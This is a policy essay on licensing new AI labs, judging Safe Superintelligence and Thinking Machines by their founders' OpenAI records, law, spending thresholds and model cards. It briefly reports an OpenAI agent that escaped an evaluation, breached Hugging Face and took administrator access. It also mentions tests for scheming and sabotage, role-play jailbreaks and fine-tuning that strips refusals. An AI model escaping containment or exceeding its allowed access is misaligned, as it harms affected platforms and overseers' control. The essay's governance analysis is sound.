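# Inferring a new AI lab's safety capability from its founders' and parents' records

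## What a licence for a new AI lab would have to establish

A frontier AI licence is official permission that a developer must get before training or deploying the most capable AI models. A licensing body would have a fairly clear task with an established developer such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, because it could examine years of releases, incidents and corrections. A new lab is too young to have such a record, but its founders may have spent years at one of the older companies, and a large corporation may own it or pay for its computers. The licensing body would then have to decide how far the records of these founders and backers should count for or against the applicant.

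The licensing body needs to establish the applicant's safety capability, which is its ability to find, judge and control the dangers of its own work through staff, procedures, resources and authority. Authority is easy to overlook, but a team that finds a fault in a model is of little use if it cannot delay the release. Safety capability depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation acts when safety conflicts with speed or profit. The usual evidence for both is a track record, the documented history of how an organisation or person handled hazards, including decisions, incidents and corrections.

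An applicant can prove some of this on paper. It can list its staff and their qualifications, hand over its procedures, show that it has money for security and testing, and point to the clause in its charter that lets a safety officer stop a training run. But no document written before the first launch can establish whether anyone will invoke that clause in the week before a launch, with a competitor ahead. A track record would ordinarily help answer that question, but a new lab has none, so a licensing body would be tempted to rely on the records of its founders and parents instead.

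An incident in July 2026 suggests that a regulator should assess the company as well as test the model. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, which prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, and that it involved an unreleased model. A regulator could learn from the score on such an evaluation how well the model attacks computer systems, but not whether the company could keep the test contained, which OpenAI failed to do. A licence to train would also have to be decided before there was a model to test.

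### The law in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States appears to have no general federal or state licence for AI developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order expressly withholds authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. States have moved ahead on regulation "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

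California (S.B. 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (S.B. 315) rely on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites the three measures as examples of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, documents in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit serious risks. Developers must also report to the state. New York's legislature justifies reporting in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as a way for the government to keep watch in case dangerous capabilities emerge. Once a developer has published its framework and filed its reports, it does not have to wait for approval.

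The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. It does not require them to get a licence before training or releasing one.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan bill that would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license independent verification organisations rather than developers. These organisations are private bodies that assess whether the very largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. An applicant would have to submit a plan setting out its methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action and the technical qualifications of its personnel. The Under Secretary would have to find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry.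 The licence could be revoked on several grounds, including that models the verifier has passed turn out to carry unacceptable risk, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

The verifiers licensed under these provisions would be in much the same position as a new lab. None has held such a licence before, and many would presumably be young organisations. The drafters proposed licensing verifiers based on their plans and the qualifications of their people, then revoking the licence if they later perform badly. They did not propose the same for developers.

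A large developer must instead register. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This resembles a licence, but the registration clause gives the Under Secretary no ground for refusing a statement. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the preceding five years. Founders are named only if they meet that threshold. The government would learn who the owners are but would not have to assess them.

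The bill's annual compliance audit is also of limited help with a new lab. A lab that grows into the "large" category has 90 days both to publish a safety framework and to retain an outside auditor, who reports on whether the lab has complied with that framework. At the first audit, the auditor may have little conduct to examine.

Since October, the politics have changed more than the substance. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is reworking it and may advance it without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her outline of 19 November would preserve stricter state laws, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for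 One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Other bills come closer to requiring permission in advance. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, although MeriTalk adds that they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The agency would be clearing the model, and would consider the developer's fitness only through the information the developer must supply on training, safety tests and deployment plans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also covers the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until Congress has set up a federal agency to guard against the risks. Such an agency might well end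 up licensing developers, but the survey doesn't describe a licensing scheme.

### Size tests and the lab without sales

Most of these laws and bills reserve their heavier duties for large developers, and several measure size by revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, reasonably defends its tiers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) as a way to reach the few companies with the most powerful models and spare startups.

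A lab with no revenue can still be dangerous, however. Suppose a new lab raises several billion dollars, spends $1.5 billion of it in a year on computing and researchers, trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (the FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model) and sells nothing. The table shows where it would stand.

| Law or proposal | Revenue test | Spending test | The lab without sales |
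|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53, heavier duties | Over $500 million a year | None | Outside |
| Great American AI Act, House draft of June 2026 | Over $500 million a year | None | Outside |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Over $50 million in 36 months | And at least $1 billion in 36 months | Outside |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million from the system in the prior year | And over $100 million in computing to train it | Outside |
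| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | Over $500 million a year from AI | Or over $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None | Over $1 billion a year, spent or planned | Covered |

The June draft based its threshold on revenue alone, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, cut the revenue figure to a tenth and added a spending test, but a lab must meet both tests, so one with no sales still falls below the threshold however much it spends. Such a lab would have only the duties that apply to every frontier developer, which are to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. If it kept its models in-house, it would never have to publish that report. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend any frontier developer's work on a finding of imminent catastrophic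 risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. But with no framework, audit or registration, the Secretary would have little information beyond the lab's own incident reports.

The regulator could not fix this by rule either, because the bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. The thresholds count affiliates, so a parent with sales of its own could bring the lab into the large tier, but a lab that relies on investors' money stays out.

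Replacing "and" with "or" would close most of the gap. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that builds on its own policy framework. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework covers a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic has an interest in the spending threshold, which would bind well-funded competitors before they had earned anything, but the argument for the threshold does not depend on who makes it.

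*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company rather than a model or its uses, with no revenue test. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The inclusion of plans matters a good deal for a new lab, which has little past activity to assess under the FRONTIER Act's 36-month lookback.

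Their case for regulating the company rests on failures unrelated to a model's properties. Even before its first sale, a developer might guard a powerful algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign adversary steals it, hire people without vetting them and suffer sabotage of its safety-critical systems, or quietly abolish an internal governance mechanism meant to prevent such failures. They also consider a developer that uses a powerful model internally, say to trade on financial markets. The risk then depends partly on the staff and systems around the model.

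Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their test. The first is that a company might split its spending among several legal entities. They reply that courts and regulators have long had doctrines for looking through such arrangements, and that evasion would be conspicuous among so few firms. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a spending threshold will miss labs with dangerous capabilities if those capabilities become cheap. Here they concede that their approach would be necessary but perhaps not adequate. Some of their own evidence supports this objection. They argue against thresholds based on training compute by citing o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The spending test would have caught OpenAI, which was spending heavily at the time, but it might miss a frugal newcomer with a similar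 method.

A threshold determines only who must answer to the regulator. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the regulator should then require. The options they describe range from disclosure to supervision modelled on nuclear regulation, with operating licences, security clearances and formal training for operators.

### The model permit acts

The Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, has come closest to working out a licence for AI developers. It proposed a Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024 and a successor, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. Both are model legislation for members of Congress to draw on.

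The 2025 act described in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would require developers of frontier systems to get a permit before deployment. Independent private auditors would first evaluate the developer and certify that it had sufficient safeguards against catastrophic outcomes. A new federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand further safeguards before issuing the permit. Developers who spend less than $1 billion on training would be exempt, as would makers of narrow AI with limited applications.

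The Center lists no condition about the applicant's personnel, owners or past conduct in either account, so the permit depends on the safeguards. This has some merit, since a new lab with good safeguards would not be penalised for being new or favoured for having famous founders. But safeguards against catastrophe include people with the authority to act, and an auditor needs some evidence to judge whether they will. If the criteria don't cover past conduct, each auditor decides privately how much weight to give a founder's reputation.

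A lab applies for a permit to deploy after it has trained a model, which makes the auditor's job easier because the auditor can look at how the lab handled the training. A licence to train would come earlier, when the lab may have raised money and hired staff but has not yet faced a hard decision. At that point the applicant has the least evidence of its own, so the case for looking at other people's records is strongest.

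### Four routes for credit

Credit is the weight a licensing body gives to someone else's track record when it judges an applicant. A new lab might receive credit for the record of its founders, its other staff, a parent company or an investor.

A licensing body would naturally begin with the founders. People who had held senior posts at OpenAI set up Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, for example, which makes OpenAI the source lab, the established lab where a new lab's founders or staff worked before. To credit founders for their records, the licensing body has to separate what they did from what the source lab did, and then assess portability, the degree to which a person's performance persists after a move to another organisation. A founder whose presence was a reason for granting the licence is a key person, and the case for the licence becomes weaker if that person leaves.

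Other staff may matter more than their titles suggest. The people who design dangerous-capability tests, secure the model's weights and investigate incidents have much of the practical knowledge. A group of them who move together might rebuild a procedure that no single founder could, but they would have to do it without the source lab's tools and computers, and under managers who might not listen to them. The FRONTIER Act's drafters thought staff qualifications worth examining in a verifier, but qualifications are evidence of skill and not much evidence of how much authority staff have.

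A parent is a company that controls the applicant, so it can supply things that individuals cannot bring with them, such as a security department, an incident procedure already in use, and funding that lasts through a bad quarter. It can also order the lab to stop or to hurry. A good record at the parent therefore supports the application only to the extent that the parent's safety procedures, and the people who enforce them, actually govern the lab's work.

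An investor owns a share of a lab without controlling it. An application may list an investor with a long safety record much as it would list a parent company, but the investor cannot halt a training run unless an agreement gives it that right. A licensing body would have to read the investment contract before giving the lab any credit for the investor's record.

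## The staff and safety records of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines belong to a growing group of young labs, sometimes called neolabs, founded by researchers who left larger AI companies. In October 2026, Singh reported in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist had counted 29 neolabs founded within two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published any code. Most of the 29 therefore had very little conduct of their own to show a licensing body.

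Both labs could list famous names on an application, but they have acted very differently since they were founded. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has raised $7 billion or $8 billion, depending on the count, and appears to have released nothing. Thinking Machines raised about $2 billion in 2025 and has released two models, along with an account of how it tested them.

### What the founders did before

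Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, became its chief scientist and left in May 2024 after almost ten years. His reputation rests mostly on research that made models more capable. He took on a formal safety post only in July 2023, when OpenAI put him and Jan Leike in charge of a new team called Superalignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

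Sutskever also co-wrote the team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from December 2023. The researchers used a small model to train a much larger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising a more capable system. The large model often outperformed the small one, but usually did worse than it could with correct training data. Sutskever's documented safety record therefore includes at most ten months co-leading a safety team and a share in at least one substantial piece of safety research. He reportedly stayed away from the office for much of that time, after the failed attempt in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

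The Israeli business newspaper Globes describes that attempt as an ideological dispute in which Sutskever tried to prevent development so fast that it would endanger the public. But the board said at the time that it acted because Altman had not been consistently candid with it. A licensing body shouldn't record the episode as a safety decision without more evidence.

SSI's other two founders add little evidence of its safety capability. Daniel Levy was a researcher at OpenAI. Daniel Gross sold a search startup to Apple, worked on AI there and then became an investor. Press accounts don't mention a safety post for either. Levy may well have done safety work as part of other projects, but SSI would have to document it.

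Mira Murati, the chief executive of Thinking Machines, was OpenAI's chief technology officer. Folha de Pernambuco's *Nova empresa da 'mãe do ChatGPT' lança primeiro modelo de IA; conheça* reports that she oversaw the launches of ChatGPT and its advanced voice mode and managed the technical staff. When OpenAI's board made her interim chief executive in November 2023, a job she held for three days, it described her as a leader of the company's research, product and safety functions. She therefore had authority over safety staff, which most founders have not had. Her title doesn't show how she used that authority when a launch date was near.

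John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, did much of the work on training models with human ratings. The technique makes a model more helpful and also less likely to give harmful answers, so it is hard to say how much of his record counts as safety work. In May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left, OpenAI made him head of alignment science, responsible for research on making models behave as their developers intend. He held the post for about three months before moving to Anthropic that August, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment. He joined Thinking Machines early in 2025.

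Lilian Weng had the longest record of running safety work. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and worked on robotics, applied research and safety systems before leaving in late 2024 as vice president for research and safety, according to *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare* on the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The safety systems team worked on models the public was already using, so her experience was probably the closest of any founder's to what a young lab needs when it prepares its first release.

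Barret Zoph, Luke Metz, Sam Schoenholz and Andrew Tulloch had also worked at OpenAI. Zoph was a vice president of research who ran post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a trained model's behaviour, including what it refuses to do. The other three were researchers. None of the four appears to have held a role devoted to safety.

### Who has left

Gross left SSI at the end of June 2025 and joined Meta. Sutskever then took over as chief executive, with Levy as president. SSI lost a well-connected fundraiser but none of its founders' documented safety record, which was almost entirely Sutskever's. Globes reported that the lab had more than 50 employees in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv by August 2026. SSI has said little about who they are, so an application would have to show whether any of them has tested a dangerous model or secured one against theft.

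Thinking Machines has lost more people. Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025. On 14 January 2026, Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, announced that Zoph and Metz, both co-founders of Thinking Machines, and Schoenholz, a member of its founding team, were returning to OpenAI. The next day, two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were also reported to be leaving (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

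Murati and OpenAI gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told her staff that the lab had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the technology publication Core Memory. Bloomberg reported a memo in which Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics, and she said publicly that the hiring had been under way for several weeks.

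The accounts agree that Murati dismissed Zoph but differ over the reason. Kahn and Goldman give no details of the alleged conduct, and neither Zoph nor either company responded to them on the record. A licensing body couldn't settle the matter from press reports. Until it had seen the two companies' files, it shouldn't hold the allegation against Zoph or treat the dismissal as proof of Murati's high standards.

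Money seems to explain much of the movement. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with staff at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that people were leaving mainly because OpenAI had offered them very large pay packages. The researcher also mentioned frustration with the lab's unclear product plans, though these had apparently become clearer by then. Kahn and Goldman add that young labs may struggle to get enough chips for research. Nobody in their account complains that Thinking Machines neglected safety, so the departures are weak evidence about its safety culture. They do show how quickly a lab could lose the people whose records a licensing body had credited.

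In July 2026 Weng left too. She wrote that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before and that the workload had become unsustainable. She had considered a narrower role at the lab but decided it wouldn't work. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that within days she was back at OpenAI, working on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems.

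According to a Business Insider count cited by Dagens PS, 13 of the lab's 42 original staff had left, including three of its six co-founders. Those three are presumably Tulloch, Zoph and Metz. If so, Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave, and only Murati and Schulman remain.

The lab has grown to roughly 200 people, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. On these figures, the original team make up only about one in seven of the current staff. A licensing body would therefore learn little from evidence on the founding team about most of the people now working there, some of whom may have good safety records of their own.

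The table covers the founders of both labs, plus Schoenholz. "None known" means press accounts mention no safety post, though the person may still have done safety work.

| Lab | Person | Former post | Safety duty held there | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | Joint head of Superalignment, from July 2023 | Chief executive |
| SSI | Daniel Levy | Researcher, OpenAI | None known | President |
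| SSI | Daniel Gross | AI work at Apple, then investor | None known | Left in June 2025 and joined Meta |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Oversaw safety along with research and product | Chief executive |
| Thinking Machines | John Schulman | Co-founder, OpenAI | Head of alignment science, May to August 2024 | Still at the lab |
| Thinking Machines | Lilian Weng | Vice president for research and safety, OpenAI | Ran safety systems | Left in July 2026 and rejoined OpenAI |
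| Thinking Machines | Barret Zoph | Vice president of research, OpenAI | None known, though he ran post-training | Left in January 2026 and rejoined OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines | Luke Metz | Researcher, OpenAI | None known | Left in January 2026 and rejoined OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines | Sam Schoenholz | Researcher, OpenAI | None known | Left in January 2026 and rejoined OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines | Andrew Tulloch | Researcher, OpenAI | None known | Left in October 2025 and joined Meta |

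### Safe Superintelligence's public statements

SSI has published very little to supplement its founders' CVs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that the lab put out no research for two years, and that for much of that time its website held only a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. SSI appears to have published no safety framework.

SSI's mission statement commits the lab to "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning an AI system that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks. SSI says it will advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. That is a reasonable aim, but the lab has not publicly explained how it would measure whether safety was ahead, or what it would do if it found safety had fallen behind, so a licensing body could not check the promise as it stands.

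The founders also wrote in 2024 that their business model would insulate safety from short-term commercial pressure. SSI had no customers, so it probably did have more freedom than a company with a product to ship. By August 2026, however, Globes was reporting that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a launch. The report is second-hand, and investors don't always get their way, but a licensing body would want to know who at SSI could refuse them.

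The other source is Sutskever's own remarks, and his position has changed. According to Kahn and Goldman, he said earlier that SSI might not release any product until it had found a fundamentally better way to make powerful models safe and controllable. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now placed more importance on deploying AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. Both positions are defensible on safety grounds, but they would lead to quite different release decisions, and without a written policy outsiders cannot know which one the lab follows.

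SSI seemed close to a release in the summer of 2026. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast in early August that the lab planned to launch its first model that month. Around 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, posted that he had just got access to a new model and that it would be the year's most important release. He did not name the developer, but 凤凰网 connected his post with SSI, partly because a16z has invested in the lab. Globes reported that some experts claimed SSI had already launched the model in secret.

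As of early December 2026, SSI appears to have made no public release and published no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing. It may have run a private trial with investors and friends of the company, but a licensing body would still have nothing to examine unless SSI handed over its test results.

Unnamed experts told Globes that SSI's model could update its own weights, the numbers that determine its responses, while reading a document. Developers normally fix the weights when training ends, which lets them release the version they tested. A model that kept learning could drift away from the behaviour its testers saw. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways and that nobody had proof it would be safer. If these rumours are right, SSI would need to keep testing the model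 after release, and any application it made to a licensing body would have to explain how.

SSI might have thorough procedures that it keeps private, perhaps to protect its research. California's heavier duties don't require it to disclose them, since it has no revenue. A licensing body could ask for them in confidence. It should not assume that they exist because Sutskever once ran a safety team, or that they don't because SSI's website is short.

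### Thinking Machines' models and safety tests

Thinking Machines has a short record of its own. In October 2025 it released Tinker, a service that lets customers fine-tune an existing model (train it further on their own data). It released Inkling, the first model it trained itself, on 15 July 2026, and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, on 30 July. The lab published the weights of both, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter them. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the lab is betting that businesses will prefer a model they can customise to one they rent.

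The decision to release a model is unusually important when its weights will be public. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, tighten the safeguards and cut off a customer, but it can do none of this for copies that others have downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release irreversible and argues that releasing weights indiscriminately would not be safe.

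The lab describes three kinds of tests on the two models. First, its own staff tested for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks, ordinary misuse, and responses to harmful requests across 17 languages in text, images and audio. Second, the lab gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for violations of the lab's rules on model behaviour, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for signs that the model would scheme, commit sabotage or recognise when it was being tested. Third, in a fine-tuning study, testers trained the model further to find the worst it could do.

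The fine-tuning study matters most for an open-weight model. Testing the released version shows how often the model refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker who has the weights can train the refusals away. The lab could estimate what the model would do for such an attacker by testing versions with the refusals suppressed. This is good practice, and it suggests that someone at the lab understood the particular danger of the release it was planning.

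Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling scored 78.0 percent on the adversarial prompts of FORTRESS, a safety benchmark. This was the best score among the open-weight models compared, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 77.6 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 36.0 percent. Two closed models scored higher, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 96.0 percent. But Claude Fable 5 scored only 55.1 percent on the benchmark's harmless prompts, compared with 95.9 percent for Inkling, which suggests that some of its caution came at the expense of legitimate users. All these figures come from Thinking Machines itself.

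The card also reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests when a user frames them indirectly or as role-play, and the lab advises businesses to add their own filters. The Indian Express points out that organisations that fine-tune Inkling could become responsible for the safety of their versions. A licensing body would have to decide whether to accept that division of responsibility, since the lab cannot make anyone install a filter.

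Others found the documentation thin. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, called the model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". He also found almost nothing of interest in the accompanying statement on training data. Length is a crude measure, but a short card gives an outsider less to check, and the lab summarises most of its dangerous-capability tests without giving scores.

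Thinking Machines justified releasing Inkling on the grounds that it added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That is a sensible test for a model behind the frontier, and the lab found Inkling materially below frontier capabilities in its loss-of-control tests. A developer of the most capable models could not use this argument, because no equally capable model would already be freely available. Thinking Machines has therefore not yet publicly made the kind of decision that a frontier licence would cover.

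The amount of computing used in training supports the same conclusion. According to the release announcement, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the lab trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, the small units into which developers divide data, and the model uses 41 billion of its parameters at a time. A common rule of thumb, six times the product of those two numbers, gives about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training run. This is roughly a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a frontier model, but slightly above the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

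Thinking Machines Lab placed Inkling on the EU market on the day of its release, according to its *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026). If the estimate is right, the lab would presumably have to give the European Commission a risk assessment, and a licensing body elsewhere could ask for a copy.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights* is the closest thing the lab has to a safety framework. It came out on 31 July, after both models were public, and proposes widening access in stages. A developer would first let a limited group use the model through its servers, then offer monitored general access and hosted fine-tuning, and release the weights only when the evidence supported it. Vetted defenders would get early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers had the same tool.

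Inkling didn't go through these public stages, because the lab put it on Tinker and released the weights on the same day. Inkling-Small is a slightly better example of restraint. The lab previewed the model on 15 July but held back the weights until it had finished testing, as Willison noted at the time. The wait lasted 15 days, and it isn't clear how much of the remaining testing concerned safety.

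Thinking Machines describes the post as "a high-level framework, not a complete release standard". The post does not specify what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next or what change in a model's capabilities should halt the process. The lab promised a more detailed framework with evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions, but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

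An application from Thinking Machines could include test results and the names of four outside testers, but one from SSI apparently could not. Thinking Machines would also have to explain how much of the testing Weng had directed and who has taken over from her. The lab was advertising for safety staff at the end of July.

In June, in her first public appearance in 18 months, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). A licensing body could reasonably ask her which checks bind her own lab, including whether anyone there can stop a release she wants.

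## What a founder's record at a former lab can show

Most of the founders of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines became known for their work at OpenAI. If either lab applied for a licence, it would in effect be asking the licensing body to treat OpenAI's record as evidence about a few of the people who worked there. Judging individuals this way is harder than it looks from a CV, because a company's record also reflects its other staff, its systems and its luck.

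### The four parts of a record

A simple model splits the record that a founder brings from a source lab into four parts:

record = person + organisation + fit + chance

The *person* part is whatever the founder would bring to any job, such as judgement about danger, technical skill and the nerve to delay a release. A licensing body mainly wants to know this part, but it can observe only the total.

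The *organisation* part covers what the source lab would have had without the founder, including its testing teams, computers, security department, review boards, and the managers who listened to warnings or ignored them.

*Fit* depends on both the person and the workplace. A scientist whom the chief executive trusts may be able to stop a launch with a phone call, but be unable to stop one at a company whose directors don't know her.

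*Chance* is everything nobody at the lab controlled. A careless lab can go years without a breach because no attacker happens to find the hole in its security, while a careful one can be breached through a flaw in another company's software.

In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, Mira Murati testified that when she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Sam Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* that Murati said no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. She testified that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, found that his account differed from Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board.

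Murati herself decided to check, so that decision is evidence about her. But OpenAI already had a safety board she could send the model to, and she was senior enough to insist. At Thinking Machines she would have had to set up such a board herself, and as chief executive she would be the person it had to restrain. Outsiders know about the episode only because Musk sued. Executives at other labs may have made similar checks that never became public.

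The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins, so a licensing body can't use the verdict to judge whether Murati's account of the model review was accurate. The review board's minutes might help. If they confirm her account, this one decision would be better evidence about her than several years of OpenAI's general record, because it shows what she did when someone offered her a way round a safety check.

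### Eight years without a catastrophe

Few founders will have a documented decision like that to show. More often, they will write in their application that they spent years at a leading lab and nothing terrible happened. Three calculations show how little this can prove. Their inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured the real values.

Suppose a founder spent eight years at a lab that never caused a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is p in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of eight clean years is (1 − p)⁸. The usual 95 percent confidence limit is the value of p at which so long a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

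(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

Eight clean years therefore rule out only yearly rates above about 31 percent. Nobody would license a lab with a 31 percent chance of catastrophe each year, but one such lab in twenty would get through eight years without one. It would take almost 300 clean years to bring the limit down to 1 percent. The true rate may be far lower than 31 percent, but evidence for that has to come from something other than the clean record.

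This calculation is still too favorable to the founder, because it counts every year equally. A lab with weak models has little opportunity to cause a catastrophe, however badly it behaves. If only three of the eight years involved models that could do serious damage, the limit rises to about 63 percent.

A record can also look clean because nobody outside the lab has heard what went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised internet access by one of its agents to 26 May. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to an internal software server. A licensing body that checked OpenAI's public record on 1 July would have counted those weeks as trouble-free.

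Smaller incidents are more useful because there are more of them. A licensing body could ask how often models escaped their test environments, how long staff took to notice and whether anyone stopped the work. But it should not simply favour the lab with the lowest count, because a lab with good monitoring will find more incidents than one that hardly looks.

### How much of the record belongs to the person

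Suppose a licensing body could score many founders' records, and that differences between people accounted for a fifth of the variance in the scores. One founder's record is two standard deviations above average, which puts it in roughly the top 2 percent.

The best estimate of the founder's own contribution is a fifth of that distance, or 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 standard deviations. The organisation, the fit and the luck will be different at the new lab, and without other information the best guess is that they will be average. The new lab's predicted record is therefore only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

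Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An exceptional record usually depends on several things going well at once, and most of them stay at the old lab when the founder leaves. On the same assumptions, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the new lab has about a 66 percent chance of being better than average, compared with 50 percent if the founder had no known record. The old record helps, but much less than its place in the top 2 percent would suggest.

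This estimate depends on the assumption that people account for one-fifth of the variation. If they accounted for half, the prediction would be one standard deviation above average, and the chance of beating the average would be about 88 percent. Research in other professions on whether people's performance carries over when they change employers gives some guidance, but none of it measures safety at an AI lab. The calculation also treats the four parts as independent. If careful people tend to choose careful employers, a lab's good record is stronger evidence that its staff are careful than the one-fifth figure implies.

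A new lab could be safer than average and still not be safe enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three top developers have weakened their safety promises or found ways round them in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding standards, so it has a reason to stress such failures. But if it is right, the average lab may fall short of what a licence should require, and so might a new lab slightly above that average.

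### From evidence to a probability

A licensing body has to decide whether this applicant meets its standard. Suppose that 30 percent of new labs do, and that a record like the founder's is twice as common among labs that meet the standard as among those that don't. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the record doubles the odds that the applicant meets the standard, from 30:70 to 60:70. That is a probability of 60/130, or about 46 percent.

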